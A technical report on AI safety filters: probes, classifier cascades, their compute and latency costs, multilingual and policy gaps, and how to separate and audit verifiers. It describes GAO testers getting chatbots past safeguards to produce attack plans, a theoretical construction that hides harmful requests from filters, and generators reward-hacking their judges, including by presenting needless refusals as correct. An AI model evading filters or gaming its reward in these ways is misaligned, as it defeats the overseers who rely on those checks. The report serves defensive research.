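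The probe gives a score after every token. To reduce the effect of single odd tokens, the system uses a moving average of the scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens instead.

Like the Qwen Team with its streaming filter, they had labels only for whole exchanges, and ordinary training would push the probe to find harm even in the harmless greeting that opens a scam email. The researchers therefore weighted the training error at each token $t$ by

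$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the averaged score at that token and $\tau$ was set to 1. A token that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the greeting a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the scam later. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalise any confident alarm.

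When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final decision uses both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 33%. The second stage can outweigh a high probe score, but the probe score still affects the result.

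In tests with an earlier probe, this kind of ensemble caught more harm than either part alone and more than two separate classifiers combined. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe probably shared fewer of their misses. It was not fully independent, though, because the researchers had trained it on scores from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model whose mistakes it may share. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, but in a cascade many of those false alarms only add some computation.

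A probe works with only one generator, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. Companies that build products on another developer's model usually can't see its activations and have to use a separate classifier.

Retraining part of the generator as a classifier is an option between a probe and a separate model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the generator's last layer as a classifier and reused the computation from all the other layers. It detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the generator's compute. The researchers gave the retrained layer's compute as around 4% of the generator's, an illustrative figure because the true one would reveal confidential details of the model.

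### The arithmetic of a cascade

The same study gives the average cost of a two-stage filter as

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + e \times c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The table applies the formula to three designs, with costs as percentages of the generator's own compute. It uses 25% for the second stage and an illustrative 0.1% for the probe. The escalation rates are those of Anthropic's two cascades.

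| First stage | $c_1$ | $e$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the classifier reads everything | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Model a third the cost of the classifier | 8.3% | 10% | 10.8% |
| Probe | 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

The cascade uses about seven times less compute with the probe than with the small model, close to the eightfold saving that Anthropic measured. The probe's own compute has little effect on the total, because the second stage accounts for 93% of the 1.5%. Doubling the probe's compute would raise the total to only 1.6%, but doubling the escalation rate would raise it to 2.9%. A developer can therefore save more compute by making the probe more accurate, so that it passes on fewer harmless exchanges, than by reducing the compute the probe uses.

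Raising the probe's threshold also saves money by escalating fewer exchanges, but it lets through more harm because the second stage never checks harmful exchanges that score below the threshold. However, a cascade can have fewer false alarms than its second stage alone, because it blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. In the study of reused computation, some cascades slightly outperformed the best single classifier for this reason.

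### What Anthropic's figures are measured against

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The compute costs below are relative to the rebuilt 2025 system.

| System | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

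The 40-fold reduction in compute that the paper reports is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The production system uses about 29 times less compute than the rebuilt 2025 system.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but the system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. A filter takes up a larger share of the total compute when the generator uses less, so the overhead for Sonnet was probably higher.

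The 0.05% figure comes from a month of "shadow deployment" that began on 1 December 2025, in which the filter scored live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting what users saw. It is the share of queries that the filter flagged, including any that were harmful. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%, but it may have been lower.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the rebuilt 2025 system refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new design itself may have reduced refusals by closer to a third. The two intermediate systems refused even fewer queries than the final one. These rates come from different periods and sometimes different generators, so small differences may not mean much, but there is no sign in them that adding the probe reduced refusals. The main benefit of adding it was a large reduction in compute.

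The 1,700 hours are the time people spent trying to get past the production system. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs. The hours measure effort, not how often ordinary harmful requests get through.

### Google's two thresholds

Google DeepMind uses a similar cascade for its Gemini probes. Anthropic's probe can only pass an exchange or send it to the next stage, but the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. The filter passes requests that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to classify.

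Letting the probe flag high-scoring requests without a check by the language model saves little money, because there are few such requests. It also leaves some false alarms unchecked. But the user learns the outcome sooner, and the language model can't wrongly clear a request that the probe correctly flagged as harmful.

The best cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Elsewhere the researchers report sending Flash about 8% of requests. If all requests were equally long, the cascade formula would put the cost at about a twelfth of that of checking everything with Flash. The two figures may describe different settings, or the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. The margins of error for most settings overlapped, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater accuracy. The error rate rose when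 Flash received more requests than it did in the best setting.

Long inputs made the probes harder to train. One design, trained only on short text, missed 88% of attack requests in very long inputs. Training it on long text as well cut this to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. A new design that processes text in short sliding windows avoided most of that extra compute, missing 3% of those requests after training on short text alone. The developer has to train the probes only once for each new generator, whereas checking live traffic uses compute continually.

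*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a cascade made entirely of probes. It starts with a simple linear score and adds more complex terms only if the result is still uncertain. On one 27-billion-parameter model, the cascade often performed about as well as the full probe while using little more computation than a linear one.

### Reasoning judges at OpenAI

OpenAI has chosen to use much more compute for some of its filtering. Its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, applies a written policy as the open gpt-oss-safeguard models do. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

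OpenAI says this reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches before October 2025. That isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 23.7%, which is relative to the generator's compute alone. If OpenAI's total covers the generator and all its filters, a 16% share would mean the reasoning added 19% to the compute used by everything else.

OpenAI limits compute and delay with a cascade. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out content related to the subject, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which detects harm, these classifiers detect the topic. They send every ordinary biology question to the second stage, which therefore needs more compute, but they are less likely to miss a harmful request that looks innocent.

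OpenAI also often starts with strict policies and a large amount of compute for Safety Reasoner when it launches a model, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

A larger judge isn't always more accurate. In OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 120-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter versions of the model both had an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation test. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, the larger version scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. A developer choosing a judge for training should test whether the larger model is better on the relevant kind of harm before spending the extra compute.

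Newer models have given developers more to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says the company now monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. An internal version of this monitoring alerts staff who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An agent may take hundreds of actions for a single request, so the compute needed to check them all can grow much faster than the number of users.

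### Before, during or after display

A filter's effect on the user depends on when it runs. Suppose a generator writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and a scam email begins at token 300. In the table, we assume that the filter eventually catches the email.

| When the check runs | Wait before the first text appears | Harmful text the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole answer, before display | 12 seconds plus the verdict | None |
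| On each 200 tokens, before display | 4 seconds plus the verdict | None |
| During writing, with each token shown at once | None | From token 300 until the filter reacts |
| After display | None | All of it |

When the service holds back the whole answer, nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the generator. A small guard model adds about 0.03 seconds to the 12 seconds of generation, and even a reasoning judge adds less than 2. A faster verifier therefore shortens the delay very little unless it can also check unfinished text.

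One compromise is to hold back text and check it in chunks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to chatbots, checks 200 tokens at a time by default, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa note. After the first chunk, the user rarely has to wait, because most people take over half a minute to read 200 tokens and the generator writes the next 200 in four seconds. But a program that uses the answer reads much faster than a person, so every check would delay it.

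A probe can score each token as the generator produces it, while a separate classifier is always at least one step behind. The service also has to act quickly once text is flagged. During testing of the 2025 prototype, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text.

Checks on requests don't have to delay the answer. A small classifier can read the request at the same time as the generator and will usually finish first. In a cascade, only escalated requests may have to wait. If 5.5% of requests go to a judge that takes 1.8 seconds, the average delay is 0.1 seconds, but each escalated request waits the full 1.8 seconds. People who work on sensitive subjects will face that wait far more often than others.

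OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting for the verdict. The service can still intervene if Safety Reasoner later finds harm. This may be enough to stop a long conversation that is becoming dangerous, but it is risky with an agent that could send a scam email before the verdict arrives.

### Why re-reading costs so much

A filter that checks an answer every 32 tokens may cost far more than one that checks it after every token, if the first starts from the beginning each time. Suppose the request has $N$ tokens and the filter makes $n$ checks, one every $k$ tokens. The number of tokens it reads is

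$$nN + \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

For the average Claude.ai exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample, a filter that re-read the request and the answer so far every 32 tokens would run 19 checks and read about 373,000 tokens. A filter that read everything once would read about 19,900. Even if the repeated checks left out the request, they would read ten times as many tokens as a single reading of the answer. For an answer ten times as long, they would read 96 times as many as a single reading, because each check covers more text than the one before.

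A filter that updates its verdict after each token avoids this by storing the activations for earlier tokens and computing only the new ones. This works with most language models because they process text from left to right, so earlier activations stay the same when new tokens arrive. Sharma and colleagues added an extra output to such a model that predicts, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. ModernBERT, the small classifier that raised so many false alarms on partial answers, can't reuse activations this way because it reads in both directions, so each new token changes the activations for all the earlier ones.

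Storing activations reduces the computation needed for a running verdict, but the computation per token still grows with the length of the conversation because the model has to compare each new token with the text before it. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 16,000 tokens of context, Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate that these comparisons take 1.88 billion operations per token, compared with 1.72 billion for the rest of the model. At that length, the comparisons roughly double the computation per token. The service also has to keep the activations in memory while the conversation is active. A probe avoids this extra computation and memory use because the generator has already made the comparisons and stored the activations to produce its output.

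Specialised hardware might eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's company, Exstill, has designed a chip that it expects to generate a 14-token verdict in 0.7 milliseconds with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and in 1 millisecond with a 4-billion-parameter one. That would be almost 40 times as fast as the NVIDIA processor they tested. They argue that at such speeds a guard model could check every part of every answer, with no need for a screen that uses less compute.

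The company has not yet manufactured the chip, and its figures come from simulated circuits. The figures also exclude the time the model needs to read the text before it writes a verdict. The researchers estimate that better-tuned software on the NVIDIA processor would cut the advantage by about half. Each design supports only one model architecture, with at most 4 billion parameters, so a developer who trained with a much larger judge would have to use a smaller one to filter outputs on the chip.

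## Harm that the verifier was not built to judge

A verifier can't recognise some harm, however fast the chip it runs on. Some of these gaps exist before training starts. The verifier may work poorly in some languages, its policy may leave out a kind of harm, or the output may not contain the facts that make it harmful. If a developer uses the same verifier for training and filtering, training gives such outputs the full reward and the filter then lets them through.

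### Languages the verifier reads badly

A classifier that works very well in English can be nearly useless in Arabic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several classifiers on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in 40 languages. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 95.4% | 77.4% | 21.1% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
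| WildGuard | 93.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% | 54.9% | 43.9% |

A developer who chose by English scores would pick NemoGuard, which is among the worst in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has the most even scores across languages, but only because it does badly in all of them.

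An F1 score doesn't give the miss rate directly, but it limits what the miss rate can be. If $P$ is the share of flags that are right and $R$ is the share of harmful prompts caught, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1}$$

WildGuard's F1 score on the Arabic prompts was 17.3%. That means it caught 9.5% of the harmful ones if all its flags were right, and 10.5% if half of them were, so it missed about nine in ten unless most of its flags were wrong. In English, it caught at least 88% of the harmful prompts.

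Training rewards and output filters judge answers, where the difference is smaller. On a multilingual set of answers, WildGuard scores 74.5% in English and 44.4% in Arabic. If none of its flags were wrong, it missed 41% of the harmful English answers and 71% of the harmful Arabic ones. If a generator gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in both languages, training it until this classifier flagged none of its answers would lower that rate to about 4.4% in English but only 7.3% in Arabic. Filtering with the same classifier would remove none of the remaining harmful answers.

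Real training may do better than that in Arabic, because a generator that learns to refuse scam emails in English may also refuse some in other languages, which a filter can't do. The Qwen Team trained and tested its generator on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are in English, so its results don't measure how much refusal carries over to other languages. Adding Arabic prompts to the training set could make things worse if the verifier can't read Arabic well, since harmful Arabic answers would then earn the full reward.

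The Qwen Team built its classifier from 1.19 million examples. Almost half are in Chinese or English, 4.7% are in Arabic, and 5.6% are in languages outside the 13 most common. The team filled gaps by machine-translating existing examples into 15 more languages. Translation probably works well for harms that look the same everywhere, but a translated data set may contain few local slurs or scams that imitate a local bank. More data in a language also doesn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Indonesian has a larger share of the examples than Arabic, but the 8-billion-parameter version scores 13 points lower in Indonesian.

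The last two rows of the table show the same classifier in strict and loose modes, which differ only in how they count the Controversial label. Switching to loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, so the classifier must be labeling a lot of Arabic toxicity Controversial where it would label similar English text Unsafe. An operator who tested loose mode only in English would not know how much weaker the filter had become for Arabic speakers.

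### Harms outside the policy

The Qwen Team also wrote a test of politically sensitive content in Chinese. WildGuard's F1 on its requests is 17.8%, about as low as its Arabic score. But WildGuard scores 82.0% on a general safety test translated into Chinese, so language explains little of this failure. Qwen3Guard's policy forbids deliberately false claims about government actions, historical events and public figures, and WildGuard may follow a policy that doesn't.

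The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 88.6% on the same requests in strict mode. Since the Qwen Team wrote both the policy and the test, this is mostly evidence that the classifier learned the team's rules. Whether WildGuard's low score is a defect depends on what the developer wants to forbid. A developer who uses WildGuard for both training and filtering gets a generator that was not trained to avoid political falsehoods and a filter that lets them through. With Qwen3Guard in both roles, the generator learns to avoid whatever the classifier labels as false, and the filter blocks what remains.

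Qwen3Guard's policy also has omissions. It lists eight categories of harmful answer, including violence, illegal acts, self-harm and copyright violation. An answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine doesn't clearly fit any of them. A guard that applies this policy correctly would give that answer the top score in training and let it through the filter, and a helpfulness model might also score it highly.

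The Controversial label addresses a narrower problem. People who agree on the categories still disagree about which content is unsafe. The Qwen Team defines Controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Few examples had the label at first, so the team labelled more automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and the team marked an example Controversial if the two classifiers disagreed.

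This method finds text near the boundary that the existing labels imply, so it can't find a dispute that those labels never recorded. If every annotator treated medical advice as safe, the strict and permissive classifiers would both call advice to take the wrong dose safe, and the method would not mark it as controversial.

The third label helps a lot with borderline text on some tests and much less on others. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version before the team cleaned up its training labels.

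| Test set | Two labels only | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, requests | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| Aegis, requests | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| SafeRLHF, answers | 67.9% | 70.0% | 63.2% |
| XSTest, answers | 93.7% | 91.6% | 93.7% |

The team's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test. On English requests, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 90.0% this way, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0%. But an operator has to choose a mode without knowing which test its users' requests will resemble. The average is 86.2% in strict mode alone and 86.3% in loose mode alone, both slightly behind PolyGuard. The choice matters much less for English answers, where strict mode alone averages 83.6%, compared with 83.9% for the better mode on each test and 79.9% for WildGuard.

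A filter's mode is easy to change, and one company might want strict mode in a homework helper and loose mode in a tool for crime novelists. But the mode used in training affects every product built on the generator. If the developer trained in strict mode, the generator will still avoid scenes it learned not to write, even after the novelists' filter is switched to loose. Training in loose mode instead would encourage some answers that the homework helper's strict filter will block.

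### Harm that one output does not contain

Sometimes the text of an output isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful, whatever the policy. Suppose 100 people ask for the same fake bank email. Ninety-eight of them train bank staff to spot fraud and two are swindlers. A verifier that reads only the text gives all 100 emails the same score, so the service either helps both swindlers or turns away all 98 trainers. If a share $q$ of the people who receive a text will misuse it, no verifier of this kind can have an error rate below

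$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Only information from outside the text, such as proof of who is asking, can lower this limit; more training data or a larger judge can't. A stated purpose is weaker evidence, because the swindler can claim to be a trainer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, says in a briefing on the malicious use of generative AI that misuse is possible partly because harmless requests are hard to tell from malicious ones.

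Harm can also be spread over several requests. Businesses routinely ask for notices about account maintenance, web pages with login forms and programs that send mail to a list, but together these could make a phishing campaign. A filter that reads the whole conversation may detect the pattern, but not if the user asks for each part in a separate conversation or from a different company's chatbot. The usual training reward scores one response at a time, so the model earns the full reward for each part and no penalty for the combination.

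Harm is harder for a verifier to detect when the model is an agent. An agent that pays a company's bills might read a message with a supplier's new bank details, update the records and pay the next invoice. Each action is routine, but if the message was fraudulent, the agent has sent the company's money to a swindler. A verifier that scores each action would approve all three, and one that scores the whole sequence probably would too, unless it could check who sent the message. If this happened in training, the agent would still earn the reward for finishing the task.

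### The government tests of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Within 12 hours, each chatbot had produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Every company's safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past them with widely known techniques.

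GAO checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting locations. The errors it found included roads in the wrong places and walls that would have blocked the view of a target (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). The investigators didn't build a device, and GAO says it could not verify every step (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*). "Viable" therefore means that someone could probably act on the plan, not that an attack would have succeeded.

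The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined it in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, much of the harm lay in the combination, and a verifier that checked each answer for forbidden facts would have caught less of it than one that looked at the whole plan. The time saving seems to be GAO's judgement, though, since its summary of the method doesn't mention a comparison group working without a chatbot.

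OpenAI's reply to GAO suggests the same thing. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. So about 99% of the answers passed when judged one at a time, while GAO judged the result of the whole exchange to be dangerous. Brinsa takes this as a sign that grading answers individually misses the outcome. But the count doesn't rule out that the three bad answers contained most of the dangerous material, in which case an ordinary filter with a lower miss rate would have been enough.

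The tests are weak evidence of how often this happens. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once on each chatbot. GAO also didn't reveal which chatbot produced which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank the companies. If all four chatbots were equally vulnerable and persistent testers succeeded less than about 47% of the time, the chance of four successes in four attempts would be less than 5%. But each attempt took a trained investigator hours of work, so the share of ordinary harmful requests that get a harmful answer could be far lower.

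The tests also don't show which safeguard failed. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the generator writes it and any output filter passes it, but GAO's findings don't separate these two failures. They also don't establish whether any of the companies uses one verifier for both training and filtering. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, but Mascaro quotes it as accepting that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The swindler who claims to train bank staff does this, and a verifier that is given only the conversation can't check the claim.

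### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some generators, no efficient filter can close all of these gaps.

Their main theorem is about filters that read requests. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the generator. The filter's developers can send the generator test requests, but the filter can't see its weights or activations. Harmless requests must also be varied enough that no one can simply list them. The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a fixed, large amount of computation to solve. The classic one asks for

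$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the solver has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, as far as anyone knows, and extra processors don't speed this up. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, let $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$ can instead work out that $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits and $t$ is so large that the fast filter runs out of time while the generator does not.

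In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The proof hides the puzzle and the encrypted text in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt, and constructs a generator that extracts them, solves the puzzle and obeys. The filter can't tell this prompt from a harmless one without solving the puzzle too. In terms of error rates, its miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ on these prompts must satisfy

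$$|1 - f - m| \le \varepsilon$$

for some very small $\varepsilon$. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would miss about 99% of the hidden ones, so it does no better than blocking prompts at random.

The quantity $1-f-m$ is also, as noted earlier, the average reward advantage of a harmless response over a harmful one. This matters because another theorem covers verifiers that read the answer along with the request, as training rewards usually do. It applies even if the verifier runs longer than the generator, provided its running time doesn't grow exponentially. When such a verifier supplies the reward, hidden harm gets practically the same reward as harmless text, so training has practically no signal to learn from, and when it serves as the filter, the same harm gets through.

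For this theorem, the researchers had to construct the standard of harm as well as the generator. An answer counts as harmful if it hides a certain kind of puzzle. The generator creates the puzzle, so it can use a shortcut to solve it, but the filter can't solve it in time. The hidden puzzle stands for harm that shows only in an answer's consequences. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics. Ball and colleagues point out that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build, so the theorem doesn't rule out catching the bank email.

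Other theorems cover generators that share a secret with malicious users or publish an encryption key for them. These theorems rule out even slow request filters and need weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles, but they apply only if the generator cooperates with the attackers. Another theorem extends the main result to filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them.

The theorems prove that such generators can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them or that anyone would build one. The researchers concede that theirs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The result seems most relevant to a company that filters somebody else's model and cannot inspect it. A developer that trained its own generator has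 much less to fear from a deliberately hidden channel than from the problem shown by the Arabic scores above.

The proofs also leave several options open. The main theorem doesn't rule out a request filter with about as much computing power as the generator, because such a filter could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted generator, and who would make sure the filter itself was safe. One answer is that a filter only returns a verdict, so a developer doesn't have to trust it with as much as a model that writes code or sends email.

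Probes avoid the assumptions in a different way, by reading the generator's activations. The generator has to decode a hidden request to obey it, and a probe might detect the request at that point even if the prompt looks innocent. No theorem guarantees this, and a probe can't detect harm that the generator doesn't represent, such as the consequences of an untried business plan.

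## Choosing, separating and rechecking verifiers

A developer can't remove every gap in a verifier, but can avoid relying on the same verifier for training, filtering and measurement. Using separate verifiers costs money, and can mean that training and filtering apply different standards. Separation helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes, which the developer has to measure.

### Four arrangements

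| Arrangement | Extra cost | What it can catch | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier for everything | None | Harm that the verifier recognises but training didn't remove | Everything it misses, with no sign of it in the measurements |
| One written policy, applied by different models | A second model to run and test | Some cases where the first model misapplied the policy | Harm that the policy leaves out, and mistakes that both models make |
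| One verifier for the reward and another, with its own policy and labels, for the filter | A second policy and set of labels, and more blocks on answers that training encouraged | Some of the harm that the reward's policy or model missed | Harm that both miss |
| Separate reward and filter, plus a held-out verifier for measurement only | Compute for scoring a sample of outputs | It blocks nothing, but can reveal a rise in harm that the other two miss | Harm that all three miss |

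Using one verifier for everything can work if people regularly check some of the outputs, since its own verdicts can't reveal its misses.

OpenAI uses different models for GPT-5's safe-completion reward and the Safety Reasoner filter. Both apply the company's written policies, though not necessarily the same text.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the second model. In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, six models have F1 scores between 78.7% and 82.9% on the same moderation test. Two models with equal scores might miss the same outputs or completely different ones, and the only way to find out is to test both on the same harmful outputs.

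A filter with its own policy and labels also provides some measurement at no extra cost. The generator never trained against it, so a rise in its flags is a real warning. But if the developer uses those flags to choose training prompts or to pick the best version of the generator, the filter becomes part of the training process. A held-out verifier avoids this as long as nobody tunes the generator to score well on it, and it only has to check a sample. Running the reasoning judge on a million exchanges a day would cost about $1,450, but running it on a random 1% of them would cost about $15.

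### Different names, similar mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors.

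Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 2.6.

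For a filter placed behind a trained generator, the important number is how often two verifiers miss the same harmful output. If their miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$, that share is

$$m_1 m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two verifiers that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 4.5% if their errors were correlated as strongly as Kohli's. Errors also overlap outside Kohli's task. Lee and colleagues' counts for Jev and two open safety classifiers imply a correlation of about 0.45.

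A second verifier is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different evidence. For example, a probe that reads activations or a program that checks who sent an invoice may add more than another language model that reads the same text as the first.

### When the held-out verifier is fooled too

A held-out judge can expose reward hacking, but it can also give high scores to the hacked outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments on general helpfulness (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores. These judges then supplied the reward for several generators.

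Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most generators trained against them eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. This drop exposed the problem, which larger judges delayed but did not prevent.

Other small judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Generators trained against these judges were also rated very highly by gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these generators, they found needless refusals presented as correct behaviour. Even GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

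When small judges learned to reason without copying gpt-oss-120b, that model again detected the hacking. In these experiments, a held-out judge was still useful after supplying labels for the reward judge, but not after the reward judge had copied its reasoning. Developers should therefore record what each verifier learned from, as well as which one issued the rewards.

The judges' scores on a fixed set of answers did not predict any of this. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smaller of the two imitators did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training against them had opposite results.

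Training a model against a detector that reads its reasoning or internal activations can teach the model to hide what the detector looks for. Such a detector may therefore be more useful kept out of training than used as a reward.

### How many outputs people need to check

Human checks don't depend on any verifier, but showing that harm is rare takes a lot of them. Suppose a share $p$ of passed outputs is harmful. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

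$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean checks show that the harm rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is probably below 0.1%.

A developer who wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are harmful should plan for more than 3,000 human checks. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no harmful outputs. If people find one harmful output, they need about 4,750 checks in total to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300. These figures are correct only if people recognise every harmful output they check. If they recognise only half, finding none in 3,000 checks shows only that the rate is below 0.2%.

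Sampling answers to requests already known to be harmful is also much more informative than sampling random traffic. In the earlier example, only 100 of a million exchanges (0.01%) are harmful even without a filter, so 3,000 random checks would probably find no harmful outputs even if the filter did nothing.

### Sampling the confident passes

Human reviewers often check the cases where a verifier is unsure. In a cascade, those cases already get a second opinion, while confident passes go straight to the user. But some judges make most of their mistakes when they are confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two answers and counted the errors they made with at least 90% confidence. These made up 21% of Jev's errors on one benchmark and 12% on another, compared with 41% and 25% for GPT-6 and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An audit of only the verdicts below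 90% confidence would have missed more than half of Gemini's errors on both benchmarks.

A developer can sample some groups of outputs more heavily and correct for it afterwards by weighting each group's harm rate by its true share of the output. In Lee and colleagues' human audit, 98 of the responses had passed both Jev and Qwen3Guard. Refusals made up 94.5% of such responses in training but only 15 of the 98, which left 83 checks for the substantive responses. People found two harmful responses, both apparently among those 83, so the estimate is

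$$0.945 \times \frac{0}{15} + 0.055 \times \frac{2}{83} \approx 0.13\%$$

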